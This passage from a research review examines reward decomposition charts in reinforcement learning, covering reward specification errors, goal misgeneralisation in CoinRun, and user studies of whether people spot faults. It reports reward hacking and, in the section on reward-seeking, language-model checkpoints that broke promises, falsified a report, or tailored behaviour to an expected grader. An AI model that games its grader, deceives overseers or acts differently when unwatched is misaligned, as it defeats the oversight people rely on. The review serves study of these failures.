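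*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes a more recent example, in which agents learned to drive in simulation with a penalty for running red lights. Some avoided the penalty by crossing the junction through the oncoming lane. A chart would show a red-light penalty of zero for this manoeuvre, the same as for a car that stopped and waited. The researchers propose a further penalty for driving through an intersection while the light is red. A reader who knew exactly where the existing penalty applied could have seen the gap, but the name "red-light penalty" suggests it applies everywhere.

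### How much harm each kind did

Pan and colleagues tested nine faulty proxies in four environments. They trained agents on each proxy, using networks whose parameter counts varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and scored the agents by the true reward.

| Environment | Error in the proxy | Kind | True reward fell | Sudden transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration penalty too low | Weights | No | No |
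| Traffic | Lane-change penalty too low | Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed in place of commute time | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Health cost too low | Weights | No | No |
| COVID | Political cost missing | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid (Atari game) | Movement penalty too low | Weights | No | No |
| Riverraid (Atari game) | Survival without shooting in place of game score | Concept | No | No |
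| Glucose | Medical risk in place of cost | Concept | Yes | No |

In a sudden transition, the agent's behaviour changes qualitatively at a certain network size and the true reward drops sharply, so a reassuring chart from a small agent is weak evidence about a larger agent trained on the same reward.

Only one of the four weight errors led to a lower true reward, compared with four of the five other errors. If this pattern held generally, component charts would be best at exposing the less harmful mistakes. But the evidence is only suggestive, because Pan and colleagues chose the nine cases and the size of each weight error, and they didn't test any explanations.

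The low count for weight errors is also less reliable than it looks. In Riverraid, the weight error did no harm when the researchers varied network size, but longer training eventually lowered the true reward. For a separate experiment, one of the researchers labelled trained policies as acceptable or problematic by comparing their true rewards. For the two traffic weight errors, 7 of 10 and 9 of 12 policies were labelled problematic, although the main results list only one of these errors as harmful.

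That separate experiment tested whether a program could detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each of the three detectors scored below 60 per cent on at least one task, where guessing would score 50 per cent.

### Components that overlap

Knox and colleagues also warn about components that measure the same outcome twice. Their hypothetical example is a reward with one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs. Both include damage to the agent's own car, but the collision penalty also covers harm to people, and the repair penalty also covers wear from hard driving.

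The overlap can change what the agent does. Suppose the agent's car has to hit either a wall, with damage of 5 to itself, or another car, with damage of 6 to that car and none to itself. The agent loses 5 under collisions and another 5 under repairs if it hits the wall, but only 6 under collisions if it hits the other car, so it hits the other car. The RDX for hitting the other car rather than the wall is −1 for collisions and +5 for repairs. If the designer separates damage to others from damage to the agent's own car, the RDX for the same comparison becomes −6 and +5, and the agent hits the wall instead.

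Double counting is therefore a weight error that doesn't appear in the list of weights, and in a chart it looks like two independent reasons. If two bars rise and fall together across many situations, the components may be counting the same harm twice, or they may measure different harms that often occur together, such as crashes and late arrivals. To tell which, one has to look at how the code defines each component.

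### Diagnosing rewards from component logs

The largest tests of using components for diagnosis come from systems in which a language model writes a robot's reward as code. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write several candidate rewards, trained an agent on each, and gave GPT-4 a log of the best attempt. The log tracked how much of each component the agent collected throughout training, and its score on the task itself. GPT-4 then revised the code. The resulting rewards beat rewards written by human experts on 83 per cent of 29 tasks. When Ma and colleagues left the components out of the log, the average score was 28.6 per cent lower.

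The components helped GPT-4 improve a score that the researchers had already defined, but they are less useful when that score misses part of what people want. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, gave a simulated humanoid robot instructions such as walking up to a package and pushing it to a target. With Eureka's method, the robot learned to throw the package instead. They explain that different faults can produce similar numbers in the log. In the system they built, a language model also watches videos of the robot. Another model rated how well the final behaviour followed the instructions, from 0 to 1. Over four humanoid tasks, their system scored 0.70 and Eureka 0.47, although Eureka completed the tasks slightly more often. On 12 shorter tasks with a robot arm, the scores were closer, at 0.95 and 0.87, so the logged numbers alone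 were nearly enough.

In one round, the humanoid pushed the package with its chest. The logged reward for hand contact hinted at a problem, since it was only 0.14 at one point and 0.25 at another, but the video showed what the robot was doing instead. The system then multiplied the reward for moving the package by a measure of contact with both hands. When components are simply added, an agent can get reward from one regardless of the others, a weakness that *What Broke & Why* (2026) also describes in a reward for a language model. Multiplying them prevents this but makes it harder to say how much of the reward is due to each component.

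A simpler check compares the reward with success. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, flag a reward if agents collect more than 0.5 of it on average but complete fewer than 20 per cent of their tasks. This and similar warnings helped a language model repair its rewards. In a puzzle with a key and a locked door, agents succeeded 97.6 per cent of the time with the repaired rewards and 2.3 per cent with no extra rewards. But much of the gain also appeared when the model received only a fixed list of common mistakes. In a stricter comparison with equal instructions, none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The check also raised false alarms for running robots, because their task has no clear point of success.

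### Treating the stated reward as evidence

Designers usually choose a reward with particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore proposes that a robot should treat its stated reward as evidence of what the designer wants, rather than as the definition. In the paper's example, a designer rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly while staying off the grass. The designer expects the robot to cross only grass and dirt, but it later comes across lava.

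Let $\tilde w$ be the weights the designer stated and $w$ a guess at the intended ones. The robot calculates

$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

Here $\tilde\phi$ is the amount of each feature, such as steps on grass, that the robot would encounter if it followed the stated reward in the training environment. $P(w)$ is how plausible the guess was beforehand, and $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. $Z(w)$ is the sum of the same exponential over all the rewards the designer could have stated. A guess gains support if the stated reward leads to behaviour that scores well under that guess, compared with the behaviour that the other possible stated rewards would lead to.

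The training environment has no lava, so the robot takes no steps on lava there, whatever the stated reward. The lava weight therefore cancels out of the fraction, and the robot learns nothing about it. The robot then chooses a path that does well even under the worst of the plausible weights, so it goes around the lava. In the experiments, such robots ended up on lava less often than robots that optimized the stated reward as written.

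The fork has the same kind of gap, because any danger weight above 0.8 makes the agent go left and take Y. A designer who tested the agent only there couldn't tell from its behaviour whether the right weight was 1 or 5. A component chart shows the stated weight as if the designer had settled it. For lava, it might show a bar of zero, which could mean that the designer doesn't mind lava or never thought of it. If the robot's terrain detector misclassifies lava as the target, the chart would show a bonus for reaching the target.

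Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. The method also assumes that a weighted sum of the available features can express what the designer wants. The researchers generated the stated rewards themselves, so the experiments don't show how well the method handles the mistakes real designers make. The researchers suggest a robot could use its uncertainty to ask the designer questions.

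*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot that learns a reward from demonstrations. If a person carries a cup at very different distances from a laptop, they may not care about the laptop or may not have been paying attention to it. The robot looks for features that vary this much, names them and asks for new demonstrations. In a study with 12 people, demonstrations given after the robot had named the right feature improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a normalised scale. Demonstrations without guidance made it worse by 0.018, and those given after participants had watched the robot's current behaviour made it worse by 0.016. The gain came from the explanation together with a learning method that gave the named feature extra weight. The robot could name only features from a list that the researchers had drawn up in advance, so it could not have asked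 about a concern missing from the list.

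## Does the agent pursue the components it was trained on?

An agent may not pursue the thing it is rewarded for, even when the reward has no errors. Component values predict reward, but an observer can tell what guides the agent's behaviour only when the reward is separated from the things that usually accompany it. In the best-known example, Langosco and colleagues moved a coin in a video game away from the end of the level. They also examined the agent's value estimates, so their experiments show how a component chart could have misled a reader.

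### The CoinRun experiments

The game, CoinRun, generates new levels. The agent starts on the left, sees only the pixels on the screen and has to get past enemies and obstacles. Reaching the coin earns 10 points and ends the episode. In training, the coin was always beside the wall at the right-hand end. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the agent kept running to the right-hand end.

Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent remains competent outside its training conditions but earns little reward because it appears to pursue something else. An agent that gets stuck has instead lost its competence. To separate the two cases, they calculate the probability that a path came from an agent seeking some goal rather than from an unoptimised device. In a small grid world, this probability was 0.9999 for a path to the goal's old location and 0.07 for the path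 of an agent that got stuck. The same calculation gives a probability for each goal the agent might have, based on what it does in the new situation, but it quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

The agent's score alone can be a misleading guide to what it pursues. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The standard agent may have scored higher only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava, not because it had any interest in coins.

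Varying the coin's position during training made agents pursue it far more reliably. Langosco and colleagues found this effect when just 2 per cent of training levels had randomly placed coins. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level went on to find coins anywhere in the level.

Without such variation, it is hard to know which correlate an agent will pick up. Langosco and colleagues trained one agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. They rewarded another agent only for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and trained it in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half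 of them were useless. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied more than 100 training sequences and over 250 new environments, and found that salient features drive how goals generalise.

### What a coin bar would have shown

Langosco and colleagues used PPO, an algorithm that trains an actor to choose actions and a critic to estimate future reward. They ran the critic on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference.

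In a later test, the agent could walk through the end wall. The critic's value estimate was highest just before the wall, so an agent guided by it would have stayed there or come back. Instead, the actor had learned to move right, and it kept going through the wall in all 114 cases.

The researchers didn't draw a component chart, but one can infer what it would have shown. The reward has only one component, so the chart would have had a single bar, "coin", showing the critic's estimate. On training levels, the bar would have risen as the agent approached the coin, and the agent would then have received the predicted reward. A reader would probably have concluded that the agent was pursuing the coin, and checking predictions against returns would not have corrected that conclusion.

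On the test levels, the bar would have stayed the same when a coin came into view and risen at the end wall, where there was no coin. Comparing the forecast with the actual returns would now have shown that it was wrong. But the bar still wouldn't have shown what the actor's goal was, because the agent walked through the wall even as its expected coin reward fell.

### How the algorithm ties values to choices

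This mismatch between actor and critic can't occur in a drQ agent, because it chooses actions directly by their summed component values. But it can still misgeneralise. If it had learned the CoinRun critic's values, it would go to the wall and stay there, and its bar would still be labelled "coin".

In actor-critic methods, the agent's choices are less closely tied to the components' values. MacGlashan and colleagues train the actor to choose actions with a high summed value, but the actor is a separate network from the one that estimates those values. Training makes the two roughly match in situations the agent has encountered, but nothing guarantees that they match elsewhere. The algorithm also rewards the actor for keeping its actions unpredictable, and MacGlashan and colleagues treat this bonus as another component. A chart that shows only the designer's components therefore omits something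 the actor was trained to increase.

The link is weakest when the policy learns from the returns it actually receives, a limitation that MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge. In the simplest version, the agent changes its policy's parameters $\theta$ after each action by an amount proportional to

$$\big(G - V(s)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

where $G$ is the return that followed and $V(s)$ is the critic's estimate for the state. The action becomes more likely if the return beat the estimate, and less likely if it fell short. The estimate makes learning less noisy but doesn't change its average direction.

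Suppose the critic wrongly estimates the return at the fork as 5. Going left and taking Y returns 2, and going right returns 1. Both fall short of the estimate, but going right falls short by more, so the agent still learns to go left. A chart of this critic's component values could be badly wrong without affecting what the agent learns to do. PPO usually mixes the critic's estimates into $G$, so its critic affects learning somewhat more.

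Such a critic also estimates values only for states, so it has no values for rejected actions and can't be used to produce an RDX. A designer could train a separate model to predict component values for every action, but the agent would not use those predictions to choose its actions.

### The argument that reward is not the goal

Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that we shouldn't expect agents trained this way to pursue reward. In the formula above, reward only determines how strongly to reinforce an action. Training strengthens whatever computation produced the action, whether it was about coins, walls or something else. The CoinRun agent fits this view well, because a coin reward trained it to run right.

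Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. An agent that has earned reward for eating pizza, for example, would be a reward optimizer if it reliably skipped the pizza to get the reward. A note added in 2023 restricts the essay to methods such as PPO that adjust a policy directly.

The argument shows that an agent can earn high reward without pursuing reward, but it doesn't rule out agents that do pursue it. A network may learn to plan internally even if its training algorithm does no planning. If the network also knows that something scores its output, training can strengthen computations that work out what will score well. The CoinRun agent had no apparent way to reason like this, but a language model that has read about its own kind of training can.

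### Evidence that training can produce reward-seeking

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested this in language models. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader (the process that scores its output) and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. This is broader than valuing reward for its own sake, because it includes models that please the grader only as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification.

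*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking. The boat that circled for power-ups hacked its reward without any concept of a grader. A model seeks reward without hacking it if it decides not to cheat on a programming test because a grader would probably notice.

A reward-seeker and a model that does what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos, in which the grader preferred one thing and another authority preferred the opposite. A second copy got documents with the preferences swapped. If $R$ is how often a copy does $f$, the gap is

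$$R(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{other wants not-}f) - R(\text{grader wants not-}f,\ \text{other wants } f)$$

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over users'. The two preferences must conflict, because a model that learned only that the grader likes a certain coding style might adopt it on the assumption that users like it too.

In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. In the documents, the grader and OpenAI's leadership disagreed, with one wanting the task completed and the other wanting honesty. The models were an early and a late checkpoint from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

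| Checkpoint | Broke promise when grader wanted completion | Broke promise when grader wanted honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before it saw any documents. The gap is large because the other copy mostly kept its promise once it believed the grader rewarded honesty. In a second test, where models could falsify a regulatory report, the gap was also small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

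The grader's influence on neutral choices, such as single or double quotation marks, also grew over the run, on average across 14 coding evaluations. Results for conflicts between users, leadership and EU law changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to authorities in general. The rise in the grader's influence was clear in two of the four main evaluations and mixed in the other two.

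Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on three models they had trained to please a known authority. It mostly identified the right authority, although the model meant to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four evaluations. They also tested models Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards. On one coding choice, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

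This is good evidence that training can make a model more sensitive to its grader, since the comparison changes only what the model believes. Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. Meinke, who worked on the study, considers current models "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. But vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, and they can't rule out an unnoticed difference between the documents for different authorities.

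### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation. It presents a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more common during training. The framework predicts that, with the same computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which reward-seeking outcompetes other strategies if training is varied enough, even when it starts out very rare.

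If an agent practises 1,000 times in one environment, a habit that works only there can be reinforced 1,000 times, and so can a general strategy of finding out what the grader rewards. If the same practice is spread evenly over 100 environments, each local habit can be reinforced only 10 times, while the general strategy can still be reinforced 1,000 times.

Doing what the designer intends is also a general strategy. It scores as well as reward-seeking where the grader is right, but worse where the grader is wrong. More varied training helped in CoinRun because it separated the coin, which earned reward, from the wall, which didn't. Variety cannot separate reward-seeking from reward in the same way, and Højmark and colleagues warn that broader training may therefore fail to remove reward-seeking.

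### Situations that tell the goals apart

If Turner's account fits an agent, its reward components describe what training reinforced, and we have to find its goals by other means. If the agent is a reward-seeker, the components are closer to its goals, but each goal is a score. A large bar for honesty would then mean that the agent pursues a high honesty score, and it might lie if it believed nobody was checking.

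Two changes to the fork can separate these possibilities. Suppose the designers measure danger by counting alarms, and all the alarms work. One agent cares about food and actual danger, another cares about the recorded reward, and a third has only learned to go left and take Y. At the ordinary fork, all three have the same accurate chart, with an RDX of food −1 and danger +2. The first change puts the room on the right and the immediate exit on the left. In the second, the agent knows that the alarm at X is switched off, so X would record food 6 and danger 0.

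| What the agent pursues | Ordinary fork | Sides swapped | Alarm at X off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food and actual safety | Left, Y | Right, Y | Left, Y |
| Recorded reward | Left, Y | Right, Y | Left, X |
| Going left and taking Y | Left, Y | Left | Left, Y |

Swapping the sides exposes the habit, much as moving the coin did, and works with any agent. The alarm test exposes the reward-seeker only if the agent has beliefs about how its reward is recorded, and the tester has to change those beliefs without rewarding the agent for acting on them. If the designers switched off the alarm and kept training, all three agents could learn to take X. Højmark and colleagues avoid this problem because their models learn from the documents by predicting text, without any reward.

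A capable model may still recognise that someone is testing it. Højmark and colleagues found one that sided with users because it expected graders to reward that choice, so what looked like good behaviour was reward-seeking. Evidence from inside a model can help here. They cite Anthropic research that found an internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5. Steering the model against this representation changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward.

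## Do people who read the components notice when something is wrong?

Component charts have helped non-experts describe what an agent does and rank its priorities, but it is much less certain whether they help people notice a fault. In the one experiment whose charts turned out to contain a real flaw, most readers did not mention it.

### A strategy game with an accidental flaw

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, recruited 124 people at Oregon State University, none of whom majored in computer science or had taken an AI course. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it controls a tank in the middle of a map with four quadrants and must attack an object in one of them. The agent gains points for damaging enemies and loses points when it or its allies take damage. The reward had six components, two each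 for enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities: one for damage and one for destruction.

One group saw only the game. A second group saw the game and component charts for all four actions, and a third saw the game and saliency maps, which highlight the objects that most affect the agent's values. A fourth group saw the game with both. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted what the agent would attack, then saw its choice and any explanation their group received. At the end, they described how the agent makes decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

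Only the group that saw both charts and maps scored significantly higher than the group that saw no explanation (p = 0.005). The gap was about 23 points out of 100, judging by the statistics in the journal version, *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020). When the researchers pooled the groups, participants who saw charts, with or without maps, also scored significantly higher than those who didn't (p = 0.012).

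To get full credit, participants had to describe four ideas that the designers wanted the agent to follow: it acts consistently, maximises its score, attacks enemies rather than friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. Noticing subtler points earned only a small bonus. A participant could therefore score 100 by describing the intended design without mentioning any flaw.

The charts did not consistently improve participants' predictions. No group improved over the 14 decisions, and each group did best at several of them. Charts seemed to help most when there were enemy tanks on the map. The agent ignored tanks unless there was no other enemy, which surprised most participants. At one decision, 77 per cent predicted wrongly, many because they expected the agent to attack a weak or threatening tank. Most of those who predicted correctly had seen charts. None of the six components rewarded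 damaging tanks, which probably explains why the agent ignored them.

At another decision, everyone who had seen charts without maps predicted the agent's choice incorrectly. The agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and no group did better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Anderson and colleagues suggest that people needed the maps to see how much the agent attended to its own health. The agent's health affects how long it can keep scoring, but the chart had no separate bar for health. Similarly, thirst in the Hungry Thirsty example determined the agent's route without contributing any reward.

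More information also had drawbacks. Each chart had 24 bars, six components for each of four actions, and the group with both explanations could open five saliency maps for each bar. This group ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. At three decisions, the group with both explanations predicted least accurately and the group with no explanation predicted most accurately. Participants who had seen charts reported significantly higher mental demand than those who had seen only maps.

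Many participants with charts predicted the agent's action by imagining what its next chart would look like. Those who had charts but no maps referred to the game itself significantly less often than the other groups. Someone who reasons from one chart to the next is unlikely to notice that the charts misrepresent the game.

The charts often wrongly showed large expected losses from harming allies, even for actions that attacked enemies. The trained agent never seemed to attack an ally when it had another option, but it had learned with SARSA, so its values still accounted for the random attacks on allies it had made during training. Only eight participants mentioned this error. All eight had seen charts, and they made up about one in eight of the participants who had.

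Others may have noticed the pessimism without writing about it, since the count comes from an open question about the agent's method. Those who did notice it didn't necessarily find the cause. One of the eight thought the agent was afraid of meeting a map with four friendly forts. Anderson and colleagues had to investigate before they traced the problem to the learning algorithm, because the chart shows what the agent expects but not how it came to expect it.

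### Ranking an agent's priorities

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Septon, Huber and colleagues, reports on a narrower task. After screening, 127 people took part in a study of highway-driving agents and 159 in a study of Pacman agents. For each pair of reward components, participants judged which one the agent prioritized, or whether it gave both equal priority. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

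Some participants saw still images with component charts, and others saw short videos without charts. The researchers also varied how they chose the situations. Some groups saw a random sample of the situations the agent encountered, and others saw decisive moments, when the agent's choice of action made a large difference to its expected reward.

Charts significantly improved accuracy in both studies. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), which tested a different kind of explanation, puts the result with charts at 60 per cent of the maximum score. But accuracy was much lower when two priorities were close:

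| Comparison | Random, no chart | Decisive, no chart | Random, chart | Decisive, chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway: speeding up (reward 8) or changing lanes (reward 5) | 18% | 26% | 44% | 55% |
| Pacman: blue ghosts or normal pills, with similar component values | 12% | 30% | 20% | 31% |

In the highway task, the best group was right only about half the time. In Pacman, no group did better than guessing. Small differences like these can matter when someone is looking for faults such as a slightly wrong weight.

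Confidence did not reliably rise with accuracy. In the highway environment, people with charts were more accurate than those without, but no more confident or satisfied. In Pacman, people who saw decisive moments without charts were significantly less accurate than those with charts, but gave about the same satisfaction ratings. A reader's sense of understanding the agent is therefore a poor test of whether the charts helped.

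### What counted as a correct answer

These results also depend on how the researchers decided what each agent preferred. For the highway, they used the reward settings. If an agent earned 8 for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for driving in the right-hand lane, they said it preferred them in that order.

In Pacman, an agent's preferences couldn't be inferred from the reward values alone. A normal pill was worth 1, a power pill 5, and a blue ghost between 20 and 160, yet an agent trained on these rewards concentrated on normal pills because there were so many of them. Septon, Huber and colleagues gave the components different weights to produce three distinct agents. They then watched each agent play several full games and used its component values and actions to determine its true preferences.

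Suppose a maze has 150 normal pills worth 1 each and four power pills worth 5 each. Without discounting, an agent that expects to eat them all has a component value of 150 for normal pills and 20 for power pills. Judged by the larger total, the agent prefers normal pills. But it would give up one normal pill to get one power pill, because the power pill is worth five times as much. A participant who said that the agent cares more about power pills would be right about this trade, even though the totals suggest the opposite.

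The correct answers for Pacman therefore came partly from the same numbers the charts showed. A participant could often find the right answer by picking the tallest bar, without knowing how the agent would play. The charts also showed only the action the agent had chosen, because many of Pacman's nine actions are redundant. Participants couldn't compare that action with an alternative to see which component had made the difference. Normal pills could have the tallest bar even when the agent was turning towards a power pill, since most of the normal pills would still be there afterwards.

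The researchers based the answer key partly on what the charts showed and partly on watching the agents, so the test was partly circular. Participants with charts could see some of the evidence behind the answer key that participants with only videos could not. The chart group's higher scores show that they could read the charts, but are weaker evidence that they understood the agents.

Another problem is that Septon, Huber and colleagues trained their agents with HRA, which calculates each component as if the agent will pursue only that component. Suppose a driving agent could collect any one of the three highway rewards at every step if it pursued only that reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, HRA's values would approach 80 for speeding up, 50 for changing lanes and 10 for the right-hand lane. These values rank the reward settings correctly, but no car can change lanes at every step and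 also stay in the right-hand lane. A participant could therefore rank all three components correctly and still have a false idea of how the agent drives.

The highway charts also had no bar for collisions, although every agent lost 3 points for crashing. The three bars covered only the positive rewards, so the study couldn't test whether people would recognise a reckless driver from its component values.

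Septon, Huber and colleagues make a reasonable case for reward decomposition. Saliency maps show what an agent attends to, but people often can't tell how this affects its decision, and a map made after training may not reflect how the agent decides. Component values show what the agent expects to gain, and the agent uses them to choose. Splitting the reward also did not harm performance on the highway, where the average reward was 39 with the split and 38 without it. The researchers acknowledge that reward decomposition may have been "too suited" to their task.

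Their argument supports the claim that the charts are faithful, but it doesn't show that the values are accurate, and an agent's average reward can't show this either. The highway study is the better evidence that charts help people, because its correct answers didn't come from the agents' component values. But its participants showed only that they could recover the relative sizes of the rewards, which is part of understanding what an agent will do.

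### Adding the outcomes of alternative actions

Showing readers what would have happened if the agent had acted differently gives them more information. *Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior* (Septon, Amitai and Amir, 2023) presents one such method, called Contrastive Highlights. It forces a simulated agent to take its second-best action and then lets it follow its usual policy. A video shows the result alongside what happened after the agent's own choice.

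The same researchers, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), give fuller results in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, where they call the method COViz. They tested it with three highway agents. In the first study, each participant saw one type of explanation. In the second, each participant saw all three types, with a different agent for each type. The table gives the share of component comparisons that participants got right.

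| Explanation | Study 1 (115 people) | Study 2 (49 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary videos only | 31% | Not tested |
| Outcome videos | 42% | 40% |
| Component charts | 45% | 48% |
| Charts and outcome videos | 64% | 63% |

Charts and outcome videos together were significantly better than either alone, while the difference between the two was not significant. In the second study, participants always saw the combination last, so practice could have helped them. The first study didn't have this problem and produced almost the same result.

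The videos can reveal errors in an HRA chart. At the fork, for example, a video would show the agent taking Y, so an attentive viewer could see that HRA's food value for going left was too high. But Amitai and colleagues did not test whether people notice such conflicts. They again took the correct answers from the reward settings and did not plant a fault in any agent. Each video also covered only seven steps after the decision, too few to show consequences that come much later.

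People did not necessarily like the explanation that helped them most. In the second study, 26 of the 49 participants ranked the combination last, and one called it "too confusing". Participants' confidence did not differ significantly between the types of explanation. In the first study, the group that saw only ordinary videos had the lowest accuracy and the highest average satisfaction, although the differences in satisfaction weren't significant.

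### Agents with a faulty reward or an unwanted goal

No study from 2024 to 2026 appears to have tested whether people can use reward components to detect a faulty reward or an unintended goal. A few have tested related skills with other kinds of explanation.

The closest study is *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* by Towers, Du and colleagues (2025). They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, each with a different goal: to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, or to lose a life as quickly as possible. They then asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from an explanation. Random guesses would have been right 25 per cent of the time.

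| Explanation | Correct |
|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation from training | 53.0% |
| Expected reward at each of the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

The second explanation splits expected reward by time, whereas a component chart splits it by type. It helped people identify the agent trying to lose a life (50.5 per cent correct), but accuracy for the other three goals was close to chance. Losing a life was the only goal with negative rewards, so a minus sign was enough to identify it. Participants also picked the goal from a list of four. Someone debugging a real agent has no such list and may not think of an aim that makes no sense to a human player.

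Confidence was again a poor guide to accuracy. People who saw a description of the next action and said they were very confident were right only 20.8 per cent of the time. Towers and colleagues defined the correct goal as the reward used in training. This is a clearer standard than one based on component values, but the CoinRun agent shows that an agent can learn to pursue a goal other than its training reward.

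People can sometimes find a fault when an explanation draws attention to it. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) describes a test with two agents playing Space Invaders, one of which couldn't see the position of its own ship. The explanations showed how the scene would have to change for an agent to act differently. The share of people who identified the flaw rose from 57 to 90 per cent after they saw the explanations, according to *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026). However, the fault was in the agent's input, and its reward was sound.

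Other results are less encouraging. In *ACTER* (2024), non-experts saw examples of car crashes with explanations of how different actions could have changed the outcome, but the explanations did not make them better at diagnosing or correcting the failures. *ASQ-IT* (2023) let people search for clips of a driving agent's behaviour, and one of the faulty agents in the study switched from normal driving to trying to hit other cars. Rachum and colleagues report that people who saw a fixed selection of clips made better first guesses about the fault than people who could search. Searching was more helpful only after people had used it to check their guesses.

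The robot study by Merker and colleagues involved a faulty reward, but participants didn't have to find the fault themselves because the robot told them which feature it was unsure about. The researchers also told them in advance what the robot should do. Reading a reward function directly can be difficult. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, 55 per cent of participants who saw only the reward functions did no better than chance at picking ones that would improve the agent's policy.

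Rachum and colleagues found no earlier study that compared several explanation methods on the same set of planted faults, and they have proposed a benchmark to do so. A language model would receive a broken agent and one explanation method, such as reward decomposition, and try to repair the agent. The benchmark would score the repair by the share of lost performance it restores:

$$\text{score} = \frac{P_{\text{repaired}} - P_{\text{broken}}}{P_{\text{healthy}} - P_{\text{broken}}}$$

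where $P$ is performance on the task. If a healthy agent scores 100, the broken one 20 and the repaired one 80, the repair scores 0.75. The language model would also attempt each repair without any explanation method, to show how much the method adds.

In one of the planned faults, the reward for a large treasure is 1.5 instead of 10, so the agent stays near small treasures worth 1 each. A component chart could correctly show that the small treasures would bring more reward in total. To find the fault, the person debugging the agent would still have to suspect that the large treasure should be worth more.

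Rachum and colleagues have not yet run the benchmark. They predict that for at least one fault, some explanation method will lead to worse repairs than no explanation, because a true but irrelevant symptom can mislead the debugger. They also warn that a method that helps a language model may not help a person, and plan to compare the model's conclusions with those of about 12 people with software experience.

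## What happens when designers tune an agent until its components look right?

A designer can use component charts to choose an agent as well as to understand one. The designer looks at the chart, changes a weight or adds a term, retrains the agent, and repeats this several times, then keeps the version whose chart looks best. Most designers already refine rewards by trial and error. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 people who had recently designed a reward, and 22 had done so.

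Choosing agents by their charts makes the charts weaker evidence. If designers train one agent and its chart shows a tall bar for safety, they have some reason to think the agent is safe. But if they chose it from 100 agents because its safety bar was the tallest, the bar's height may partly reflect luck or a flaw in how they measure safety.

Designers also can't predict the next chart from the current one, because retraining with new weights can change the agent's behaviour, as it did at the fork. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) makes the related point that building preferences into a prediction model's training changes what it learns, while applying them to its finished predictions does not.

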